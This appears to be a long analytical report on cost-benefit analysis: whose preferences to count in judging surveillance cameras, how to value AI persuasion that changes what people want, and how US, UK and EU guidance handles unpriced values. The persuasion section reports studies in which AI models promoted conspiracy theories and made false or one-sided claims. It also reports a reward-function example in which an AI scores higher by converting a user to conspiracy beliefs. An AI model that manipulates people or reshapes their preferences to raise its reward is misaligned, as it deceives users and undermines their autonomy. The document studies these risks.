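Willingness to pay is hard to measure even for attractive commitments. A survey might well find that the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, which comes to more than $1 billion. But the same survey would probably produce $5 for each of a thousand other causes, and few people have $5,000 a year to spend on them. Posner and Sunstein note that Americans give only about 2% of GDP to charity. A survey that asked only about the cameras could overstate what both Carl and his opponents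 would actually give up.

### What people want for themselves

Matthew Adler and Eric Posner had taken a stricter view in *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006). They defended cost-benefit analysis as a rough guide to overall well-being, but argued that getting what you want improves your well-being only if you want it for your own sake and would still want it if you were well informed. They concluded that analysts should leave disinterested preferences out. The economist Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others, kind or malicious, when that concern does not affect their own welfare.

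This rule has a principled basis if the assessment is meant to measure how well people's lives go, because a wish about a stranger's life is poor evidence of how well the wisher's own life goes. The rule need not conflict with the dolphin argument, since Sam's unhappiness is part of his own life. Some of his $1,000 reflects what he would suffer, but some may reflect only what he thinks is right, so the analyst can't assume that all of it measures a benefit to him.

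Another reason to leave out concern for others is that including it can lead to double counting. Suppose Ana would pay $60 for the cameras but her share of the tax is $70, so she would lose $10 overall. Her brother wants her to be happy and says he would pay $20 to make her safer. An analyst who adds his $20 will find a net benefit of $10. But her brother cares about her tax bill too, and if he knew she would be worse off overall, he would not want the city to go ahead. Zerbe rejects this argument against counting moral sentiments. He says it ignores the cost of actually compensating losers and fails once the analyst includes that cost.

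The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different charge of double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1978), in a passage that Posner and Sunstein quote. In his example, a city is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Many people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If the city counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from the preference of somebody "who takes pleasure in his success".

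Posner and Sunstein doubt that this is double counting, since the admirer and the swimmer have separate preferences. They add that the problem does not arise for an American troubled by suffering in Rwanda. They seem right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's objection has more force when the outsiders are hostile. Suppose a man from the minority would lose $90 from being watched, and nine neighbours would each pay $10 to have him watched. All ten preferences are separate, but the total is zero because his neighbours' dislike of him has cancelled out his loss.

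One could respond by ignoring every preference about how other people should live or fare, but that would exclude the preferences of the minority's defenders as well as Carl's. The economist John Harsanyi would have excluded fewer preferences. He defended utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being. He first replaced what people want with what they would want if they had the facts and reasoned carefully, which is harder to work out when a product has changed their wants. He then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they were fully informed.

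Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards Carl can't oblige anyone to help him hurt a third person out of spite. Carl still belongs to the moral community and his other preferences still count. Harsanyi could accept that Carl would enjoy hurting someone and still deny that this enjoyment gives Carl a claim on anybody. Adler and Posner, by contrast, exclude a preference when satisfying it would not improve the person's life.

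Harsanyi's list covers the crudest version of Carl's case but not the mayor's. She may simply want to stay in office and have no ill will toward her rivals. Excluding that desire requires a theory of which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi thought such a theory would be a major step forward, but he did not provide one.

Instead of deleting answers, an analyst could also ask people what they would pay if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Beeson, Chilton and colleagues model what people would pay behind this "veil of ignorance" in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*. Carl might offer less for the cameras if he could turn out to belong to the minority, and the mayor might offer less if she could turn out to be the rival. However, people may find it hard to set aside who they are when they answer.

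### Leaving some effects out of the sum

According to Acland (2021), in *What's in, what's out?*, economists usually define cost-benefit analysis by the compensation test, which requires them to include any effect that people would pay for. Yet they leave out rights and the fairness of the distribution, which people would pay for. Analysts who use willingness to pay implicitly accept consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the proper judges of what they should have. Acland would therefore change the definition to count only effects for which that principle ought to govern.

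Ana's comfort at the bus stop is a good candidate for counting as a benefit, because nobody can judge what it is worth to her better than she can. Carl should not be able to use his money to settle whether the city may single out a minority. Under this rule, the minority's friends can't use theirs to settle it either, and whoever makes the final decision must answer the question.

Acland also argues that including an effect that does not belong is a worse mistake than excluding one that does. This is plausible because the council can still consider a relevant effect that the analyst left out of the total, but it may never notice that the total includes $300,000 that reflects prejudice.

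But the second mistake could be serious for Ben. If his anonymity is a right, the sum excludes it but still includes Ana's sense of safety. A council that reads only the total will then see a large benefit and no loss of privacy. The rule works only if officials take the separate part of the report as seriously as the total.

People can also disagree about where the boundary lies. Zerbe says that Acland and David Greenberg would adjust for the fact that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than a rich one, but would leave out judgements about whether equality is good in itself. He sees no theoretical reason to exclude those judgements if people would pay for equality, though he concedes that analysts often lack the data.

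### Two neighbours and a paradox

Preferences about other people's lives cause a further problem. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argues that a liberal society should leave some choices to the individual, such as whether to have pink walls or white ones, or whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if the majority would prefer that you chose differently. He proved that even a very weak commitment to this freedom can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

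Suppose two neighbours, Dana and Eli, distrust each other. The city can put a camera on either front door. Each of them would pay $30 to keep their own door unwatched, and $50 to have the other's watched. Compared with no cameras, their gains and losses are:

| Who is watched | Dana | Eli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli only | +$50 | −$30 | +$20 |
| Both | +$20 | +$20 | +$40 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
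| Dana only | −$30 | +$50 | +$20 |

Suppose the city lets each of them decide about their own door. Whatever Eli does, Dana is $30 better off without a camera on hers, so she refuses it. Eli refuses for the same reason, so neither is watched. But each would rather both were watched than neither. The city therefore cannot respect both their private choices and their unanimous preference.

Every option in the table loses to another one. "Both" loses to "Eli only", because Dana decides about her own door and wants the camera off. "Eli only" loses to "neither", because Eli decides about his own door and wants the camera off too. "Dana only" also loses to "neither", because the decision about Dana's door is hers. "Neither" loses to "both", because Dana and Eli both prefer "both". The argument uses only their rankings, so it would still hold if economists could not compare Dana's dollars with Eli's.

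Sen's theorem generalises this. He asked for a method of social choice that works whatever preferences people have, follows any unanimous preference, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. No method can do all of this and always find an option that no other beats. The "Paretian" in his title refers to the unanimity requirement, which economists name after Vilfredo Pareto.

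Sen's best-known example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. As Econlib retells it, Mr Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd read it. Mr Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, Lewd reads the book, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

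Laundering removes the conflict between liberty and unanimity by excluding the two $50 payments, since each concerns somebody else's door. Watching both Dana and Eli passes by $40 if the analyst counts everything they would pay, but fails by $60 without those payments. Excluding them seems right if the neighbours are merely nosy. But if Dana is afraid of Eli, she would be paying the $50 for her own peace of mind, and an analyst who counts self-interest has to include it.

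Another response is that Dana and Eli could sign a contract in which each accepts a camera. Nobody would then be overriding their private choices, because they would have consented. This works well for two neighbours, although each would be tempted to unplug the camera afterwards and somebody would have to stop them. It works less well for a city of a million people. The city's analysts can estimate that most residents would prefer universal monitoring to none, but that preference doesn't mean the residents have agreed to be monitored.

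Changing the definition of freedom does not remove the problem either. Republican philosophers hold that a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere with him at will, which naturally expresses Ben's worry about the cameras. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that this definition is formally very close to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on the rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect each other's choices.

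### Three payments under the four rules

Suppose the city's analysts have these estimates, in thousands of dollars a year, which exclude the cost of the equipment. Residents like Ana would pay 500 to feel safer. The people the cameras watch would lose 400. People like Carl would pay 300 to see the minority watched, and the mayor and her allies would pay 100 to track their rivals. Other residents, who have nothing to fear from the cameras, would pay 250 to stop the city singling anyone out. Of this amount, 150 reflects distress they would feel and 100 reflects principle alone. In rows that mention the law, the law forbids what Carl and the mayor want.

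| What the analyst counts | Carl's group | The mayor's group | Objectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +300 | +100 | −250 | +250 |
| Everything the law allows | 0 | 0 | −250 | −150 |
| Moral concerns that affect welfare, within the law | 0 | 0 | −150 | −50 |
| Self-interest only | 0 | +100 | 0 | +200 |
| Consumer sovereignty, with privacy as a consumer good | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Consumer sovereignty, with privacy as a right | 0 | 0 | 0 | +500 |

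Each total also includes the 500 for safety. All but the last include the 400 loss to the people watched, which the analyst in the last row would report separately as a possible violation of rights. The figures are invented, but every analyst has the same facts, and two of the six totals are negative.

Every rule counts Ana's sense of safety, but a survey that asks what people would pay to feel safer will also reach residents who feel safe only when somebody is watching the minority. If 200 of the 500 comes from them, some of Carl's preference has been counted as safety. The self-interest rule cannot remove it, because these residents fear for their own lives. Better information might remove it if the fear is mistaken. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide whether the legal objection to discrimination extends to fears based on prejudice. If it does, the total falls from −50 to −250.

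Whether Carl's willingness to pay counts depends mostly on the law and his motives. If he acts on principle and would feel no worse without the cameras, both welfare-based rules exclude it. If he would be distressed, Posner and Sunstein's rule excludes it only where the law bans discrimination. The result under the self-interest rule is unclear, because distress at other people's freedom may or may not be part of one's own welfare. Harsanyi would exclude it as malicious, but Carl could deny malice and say that he wants order.

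The mayor is a harder case for the self-interest rule, which is meant to exclude busybodies. Her wish is clearly self-interested, since the cameras would help her keep her job. The rule therefore counts her wish but excludes the 250 from people who object to the system on other people's behalf. Adding a legal limit lowers the total from +200 to +100, but tracking rivals may be legal in a country where the ruling party writes the surveillance law. Acland's rule handles her case better, since there is little reason to treat public power as a consumer good.

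### Whose moral judgement?

The compensation test was meant to keep the analyst's values out of the result. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that economists had no scientific basis for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks designed the test to avoid such comparisons, and left politicians to decide whether winners should actually compensate losers. Hicks feared that otherwise an economist's conclusions "would depend on the scale of social values held by a particular investigator", as Zerbe quotes him.

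Laundering preferences brings those values back into the analysis. Calling Carl's preference malicious is a moral judgement. An analyst who relies on the law has to decide whether the law deserves that reliance, and Zerbe implicitly concedes this by relying on law where it is legitimate, "as in a democratic system". Acland needs a view about which effects people ought to control. Even the self-interest rule depends on a theory of what makes a life go well, which philosophers dispute.

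Defenders of excluding some preferences can reply that counting all of them isn't neutral either. An analyst who counts Carl's $60 alongside Ana's has judged that a wish to see people watched deserves the same treatment as a wish to get home safely. This reply seems to answer the complaint that only analysts who exclude preferences are moralising, but it doesn't show which preferences to exclude.

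Those who rely on the law can also reply that legislators made the judgement and the analyst merely follows it. In a working democracy this is a real advantage, because voters can remove legislators but not an economist. Posner and Sunstein consider going further and taking all moral values from statutes, but they object that statutes often let agencies choose how strict a rule should be, and that an appeal to democratic values is then too vague to settle the matter. For example, a statute that allows cameras "for public safety" would not determine how an analyst should treat Carl's case.

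Whittington and MacRae accept that analysts cannot always resolve questions of standing, and suggest that experts work them out with the political community. That advice is sensible for Carl's payment. The analyst can show the council the total with and without it, and let elected members defend their choice in public. The advice is riskier for the mayor's payment, because she is one of the politicians the analyst would consult.

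## How can persuasion be valued if it changes what people want?

The rules for handling Carl's and the mayor's payments determine which of people's existing preferences to count, but an AI that persuades people changes those preferences. Suppose Fay enjoys eating meat and would pay $40 not to become someone who thinks it is wrong. A chatbot then convinces her that it is wrong, and now she would pay $60 to keep her new view. An analyst who asks her before the conversation enters −$40 for the change, and one who asks her afterwards enters +$60. If the chatbot convinces a million people like Fay, the analysts' totals differ by $100 million, even though they agree about everything that happened.

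Analysts who use willingness to pay assume that a product leaves people's preferences unchanged. This is true of a kettle, and of some persuasion. If a chatbot tells Fay that her kettle is faulty, she will pay less for it, but she wants to avoid a shock just as she did before. The analyst can treat this as correcting a factual mistake, like Ben's belief that the cameras never catch anyone. But after the conversation about meat, Fay judges her dinners by a different standard, and neither her old preferences nor her new ones give the analyst a neutral measure of value.

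Adding the two figures gives +$20, but the persuader controls the second figure. A chatbot that made Fay twice as devoted to her new view would raise the total to +$80. Each figure is also the amount she would pay to stay as she is, so if people simply dislike the thought of losing their convictions, neither figure shows which view is better for her.

Persuasion can also change other values in the assessment. With Ana's gain at $60 and Ben's loss at $90, the cameras failed the compensation test by $30. If the company selling them ran a chatbot that persuaded Ben to value his loss at only $50, they would pass by $10, even though the company had not improved the cameras or paid Ben anything.

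In *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, Silverman (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis has always had this problem. Analysts assume that preferences exist before markets and other institutions, and try to discover them. He thinks institutions help form preferences, so there is nothing fixed to discover. He would let people work out their values in public deliberation, including inside regulatory agencies, and leave economists to find the cheapest way of achieving the resulting goals.

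His argument makes it hard to claim that Fay's taste for meat was her natural preference, since her parents and years of advertising shaped it too. But it doesn't follow that every influence is equally good. Public deliberation isn't safe from AI either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

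### How far AI can move people

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to "very effectively persuade" them otherwise, responded to that evidence over three rounds. The conversations took about eight minutes and reduced belief by about 20%, an effect that was still present two months later. Belief barely changed among people who discussed an unrelated topic. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their data in September 2026, which cut the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044 but did not change the 20% reduction.

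That experiment mostly concerned old theories, on which the model had plenty of evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested new ones, within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Among 1,514 believers across the two experiments, talking to the debunking AI reduced belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with talking about something else. The longer-term evidence is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking AI were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life. After the Kirk experiment, those who had talked to it were no less suspicious about an attack on a church, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

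AI can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards on, did about as well in both directions.

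The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults of assigned positions on 707 issues. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

People will also act on what an AI tells them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with an AI made British adults 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest between AI and human experts, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

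The participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, and a campaign may struggle to get the same attention from strangers. But chatbots can change people's minds even without instructions to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans chatted with leading models, and about 44% of those who discussed policy proposals said the conversation had changed their views. A cost-benefit assessment of an ordinary assistant may therefore need to include persuasion too.

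An assessor cannot count the ability to persuade as always a benefit or always a harm, because it can serve such different ends. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes an AI system for combining the results of studies, lists persuasion experiments on the HPV vaccine, smoking bans and gun laws. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the same four chatbots argued for a left-wing position on immigration and a right-wing one on the minimum wage. An advertiser could use them to sell shoes, and a government could use them to get people to report their neighbours. Judging each use separately settles some cases, but people who disagree about eating meat could still disagree about whether Fay's chatbot is correcting an injustice or spreading propaganda.

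### Before or after?

One way to value persuasion is to use the preferences people had before they were persuaded. The persuader then can't gain by changing the standard used to judge him. By this method, Fay's entry is −$40.

This standard would also count much education as a harm when the pupil did not want to change. Someone who would have paid to keep believing that the moon landings were fake would count as harmed by the debunking experiment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and keeps serving those wishes. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would later have questioned them. The paper also borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is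 to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that kept serving his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

Judging persuasion by a person's later preferences relies on the views of the person who lives with the result, but it also endorses any persuasion that works well enough. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. A reward function scores each action the AI might take by what Bob wants at the time. At first he rates seeing the material at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further viewing at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as they come in gets −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 from three viewings, so it scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. If only his final view counts, one viewing is enough for converting him to score higher. Carroll and colleagues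 argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have the same kind of incentive as the AI that adds up Bob's ratings.

Asking people afterwards whether they are happy may not reveal the problem. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the first.

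An analyst might avoid choosing a date by counting a change as an improvement only if the earlier and later person agree. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), a work of behavioural welfare economics, takes a similar approach to measuring welfare when people choose inconsistently. Under its criterion, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Fay chooses her old view before the conversation and her new one afterwards, so neither counts as better and she gets no entry.

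Bernheim and Rangel's rule never overrules what people choose, but they concede that it is "not universally discerning". It will usually yield no ranking in cases of persuasion, because successful persuasion reverses a choice. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test for AI, which permits a course of action only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. Doing nothing is the only option that passes this test in Bob's case.

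Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements of their rule, and a natural one would be to ignore choices based on false information. If the chatbot lied to Fay, the analyst drops her $60 and enters −$40. If it told her the truth, both choices count and the rule again gives no answer.

Bob's ratings would look the same if the AI gave him piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved. In that case, most people would call the AI a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues likewise argue that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right standard. An assessor therefore needs to know more than what Bob wants and when he wants it.

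### Better-informed preferences and objective goods

One such thing is whether Fay's preferences rest on the truth. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. This suggests using Fay's informed preferences, as Harsanyi would. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli defends this kind of view against several objections, including that nobody could feasibly work out what the informed preferences are.

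That objection is serious in Fay's case. She might settle on vegetarianism if she visits a slaughterhouse first, and on eating meat if she first spends a week with a farmer she likes. She could be well informed and sure of her view in either case, so the analyst would again have two figures. And if she asks an AI for the information, what it chooses to tell her could determine which view she adopts.

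DeliberationBench uses real people to find out what opinions people reach after reflection. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Researchers record their opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues compared the opinion shifts in four such polls, covering 65 proposals, with the shifts among people who discussed the same proposals with one of six AI models. The average shifts tended to go in the same direction. There was no such pattern among people who chatted to the AI about travel instead.

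This is moderately good news about ordinary chatbots. But the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 on a 10-point scale, and the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar results need not come from similar reasoning. A chatbot that misled half its users in one direction and half in the other might also show the same average change as a poll in which nobody changed their mind.

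An objective account of well-being lists things that make a life go better whether or not the person cares about them, such as health, knowledge and friendship, so the assessment doesn't depend on what Fay wants. On this account, talking someone into a vaccination or out of a false conspiracy theory is usually a benefit, and a persuader can't raise someone's measured well-being by making them pleased with a worse life.

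The trouble is that somebody has to write the list. If a government puts loyalty on it, propaganda that increases loyalty counts as a benefit. In Fay's case, whoever writes the list would have to decide whether giving up meat for ethical reasons makes her life better, which is close to what she and the chatbot were arguing about. Measurement is also a problem. Bernheim prefers to define welfare by people's choices, partly because he thinks measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

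### Judging how the AI persuades

An analyst can judge the process of persuasion instead of its result, by asking whether the persuasion is truthful, open to scrutiny and possible to resist. This is attractive because people who disagree about meat may still agree that the chatbot shouldn't lie to Fay. The judgement can also determine which dollar figure to use. The analyst enters +$60, based on Fay's later preference, if the conversation was fair, and −$40, based on her earlier preference, if it was unfair.

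The main objection is that a good process can have a bad result, and vice versa. For example, a lie might persuade someone to get a vaccination that saves his life. The analyst can partly answer this by counting the health benefit separately, but she will need one of the other standards to value it.

The 2025 political experiments give a worrying indication of how AI would do on the truthfulness test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they packed conversations with factual claims, but that instructing them to do so made the claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction and 78% without it. But when the researchers told another model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims, in which case a rule against falsehood would not make an honest persuader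 much less persuasive.

Volume also makes scrutiny harder. In the 2026 contest, elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and moved opinion by 4.6 points more. Its advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, though the debaters had also received extra coaching by then. Few people can check 300 words of statistics before the next 300 arrive, so a company that wanted to pass this test might have to make its product less persuasive.

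It is harder to say when people can resist persuasion. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. Many people held out, but there is no agreed rate at which persuasion counts as irresistible. Tailoring arguments to personal details, which many people would consider manipulative, added less than one point in the 2025 experiments.

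The petition experiments are also difficult to classify because some of the AI's strategies, such as building up from small commitments to larger ones or making people imagine their regret, don't depend on giving people new information. All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, mostly among people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an approach changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. An assessor could say either that the AI helped supporters do what they already wanted, so that ordinary willingness to pay still works, or that it pressured them.

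### Accurate but one-sided persuasion

The process standard would settle most disputes if unfair persuasion always involved false statements. In their third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted theories, 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% without the instruction, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. In about 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing facts. Its ability to debunk theories hardly changed.

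The remaining 4.6 points are a problem because about nine in ten of the theories were false, yet the AI could still make people more confident in them by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An assessor who checked each sentence would pass many of these conversations. She could instead check whether the overall impression was true, which is possible for most conspiracy theories but not in Fay's case. If the chatbot described slaughterhouses accurately but never mentioned farms that treat animals well, whether that omission matters depends partly on whether killing a well-treated animal is wrong.

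Banning all one-sided persuasion would be too broad, because most vaccination campaigns and defence lawyers are instructed to argue in only one direction, as the AI in the 2024 experiment was. One could make an exception for persuasion towards a true or good conclusion, but this would again mean judging persuasion by its result, and people who disagree about meat will disagree about which conclusions qualify.

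A milder rule would let an AI argue for one side if it says so and opponents can reply. People would probably learn something from the disclosure, because participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies about as unbiased as the one that debunked them. Replies can also work. In the first conspiracy experiment, a corrective conversation lowered belief in the promoted theories to almost 6 points below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, it included an admission that the AI had misled people, and there were specific false claims to correct. An opponent replying to an accurate but one-sided AI would have none of these advantages and might be unable to afford an equally persuasive AI.

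Splitting the entry by how people were persuaded therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't always end it. Suppose a chatbot convinces 1,000 people like Fay, and two assessors agree to enter +$60 for each fair conversation and −$40 for each unfair one. If one assessor judged all 1,000 conversations fair and the other judged them all unfair, the first would enter +$60,000 and the second −$40,000. Now suppose they agree that balanced conversations are fair and deceptive ones are unfair, and disagree only about those that are accurate but one-sided.

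| Balanced | Deceptive | One-sided | Total if one-sided is fair | Total if one-sided is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 300 | +$40,000 | +$10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 700 | +$40,000 | −$30,000 |

In the first row, both assessors find a net benefit, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. In the second, they reach opposite verdicts. Advertisers and political campaigns have little reason to pay for balanced conversations, so their cases will usually look more like the second row.

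## What do official rules do with values that have no price?

Governments must decide on face-scanning cameras and persuasive chatbots while people still disagree about their value. Officials usually put a price on as many effects as they can and describe the rest in words. The weight given to those descriptions depends on the official guidance and on whoever makes the final decision, unless a law already bans the use.

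### How officials build an impact analysis

A regulatory impact analysis is a government agency's account of the expected benefits and costs of a proposed rule. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews these analyses. An agency has to write one if it expects a rule to affect the economy by at least $100 million in any year, or to materially harm something like jobs or public safety. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that benefits, costs or transfers of money can each meet the $100 million threshold on their own.

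Suppose an agency wants to stop shops from matching customers' faces against a list of suspected thieves unless the customers consent. Its analysts would work through roughly these steps:

1. They explain why the government should act. The reason need not be economic, since OMB accepts that a rule may exist to protect privacy or personal freedom.
2. They forecast the baseline, including how many shops would scan faces if there were no rule.
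3. They set out alternatives, such as requiring a sign at the door instead of consent.
4. They predict the effects of each option, count them where possible, and price the ones they can. Say the rule would cost shops $80 million a year in new procedures and $40 million in extra theft, and would save customers $20 million in time and legal fees after mistaken accusations.
5. They discount later gains and losses. At the British government's standard rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit of £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 today.
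6. They describe the effects that have no price, show who gains and who loses, and test how far the result depends on their assumptions.

The priced entries come to a net cost of $100 million a year. But the rule would also prevent 500 incidents a year in which staff publicly accuse an innocent customer of theft, and it would let millions of other people shop without anyone recognising them. The analysts have no price for either effect.

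In guidance issued in 2023, OMB gave several reasons why an effect may have no price. Researchers may lack the data, or collecting it may cost more than it is worth. A young child cannot choose how much to pay for her own safety, and her parents' answer may miss part of its value. For dignity, civil rights, liberty and justice, OMB gave a different reason. It accepted that people could name a price for some of these, but thought a price would often misrepresent them because they may have value beyond their effect on anyone's welfare. Acland, whom OMB cites, takes a similar view that some effects do not belong in the sum.

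### American, British and European guidance

OMB's guidance on writing these analyses is Circular A-4, and the version in force dates from September 2003. In *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, Febrizio, Hay and Xie trace its first revision from a draft in April 2023 to a final text that November. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text, which OMB did in February 2025.

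Most of the political fight was over other parts of the revision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), OMB had lowered the discount rate, asked agencies to examine who gains and loses, and counted the worldwide effects of climate change. These changes generally made regulation look better, and opponents of strict regulation disliked them.

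The two versions differ less on unpriced values. In both, OMB tells analysts to list unpriced effects in a table and highlight the most important. In 2003, OMB said analysts should do a break-even analysis when unquantified effects are likely to matter, but in 2023 it said only that they might consider one. The main loss in 2025 was the explicit statement that willingness to pay should not be expected to measure the full value of dignity or civil rights.

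A bigger change is that a rule's survival may no longer depend on the analysis. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, object that the administration has told agencies to repeal or pare back rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs. An agency following that instruction could repeal the shop rule even if the rule's priced benefits alone exceeded its costs. At the same time, the administration has extended the cost-benefit analysis requirement to independent agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*.

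The UK government's Green Book, last updated in February 2026, defines a social benefit as an outcome that at least one stakeholder sees as an advantage, and a social cost as one that at least one sees as a disadvantage. Face recognition at a bus stop is therefore both, since Ana welcomes it and Ben does not. Officials should express each effect in pounds if possible, in other numbers if not, and in words if neither is possible.

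In practice, Ana's side has an advantage because crime is easier to price than anonymity. The Green Book's list of common effects includes crime and national security but not privacy or dignity. The Home Office publishes estimates of what different offences cost society, so an official can look up how much society saves when the cameras prevent a robbery. To price Ben's anonymity, the official would probably have to commission a survey of what people would pay for it, a method the Green Book warns can be unreliable, though she can still describe his loss in words.

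The government tells officials not to decide by the priced total alone. They are not allowed to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set level. A proposal whose priced costs exceed its priced benefits can still be good value if its unpriced benefits are large. Unpriced effects get their own column in a summary table, beside the totals in pounds.

Officials can also partly account for fairness by multiplying a group's gains and losses by a weight. To get the weight, they divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. If Ben belongs to a group with half the national median, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and a £40 loss counts as about £98. Officials must show the unweighted figures too. The formula adjusts only for income, so it does not account for the cameras misidentifying one ethnic group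 more often than another. Officials have a separate legal duty to consider effects like that.

The way ministers frame a proposal sometimes settles the dispute before the analysis begins. In the Green Book's example, an appraisal of signals for a new railway does not have to justify the railway itself. Similarly, once ministers have adopted a national programme of live face recognition, officials appraising one city's cameras can take the programme's purpose for granted. Officials usually assess defence proposals by cost-effectiveness, comparing the costs of different ways to achieve a benefit that nobody has priced. Applied to surveillance of a port, this method would identify the cheapest option without assessing whether the surveillance is justified.

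Framing can also protect Ben. Ministers may turn an ethical concern into a "critical success factor", an attribute that any acceptable option must have. If one factor requires the system to immediately delete the faces of anyone not on the watch list, officials can reject a camera that stores those faces, however cheap it is.

The European Commission proposes most new EU laws. Under its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines, staff compare the economic, social and environmental effects of each option and check that it complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They ask whether the option affects an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, which no benefit can justify limiting. Limits on other rights, including privacy, must have a basis in law, preserve the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

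For absolute rights, the check is a rights constraint, and any option that fails it is rejected. For privacy, the check is closer to weighing without prices. If a human guard could prevent nearly as much theft as a face scanner, the scanner may be unnecessary even if it is cheaper. But officials still have to judge what counts as "nearly as much", and people who disagree about the value of privacy may disagree about that too.

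### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis lets an official use an unpriced value without claiming to know its price. She works out how large the value would have to be to reverse the verdict, then judges whether it is plausibly that large. The shop rule has a net priced cost of $100 million a year and prevents 500 false public accusations, so it is justified if preventing each accusation is worth at least $200,000. Many people would say it isn't, though some would change their minds if the accusations often led to an arrest.

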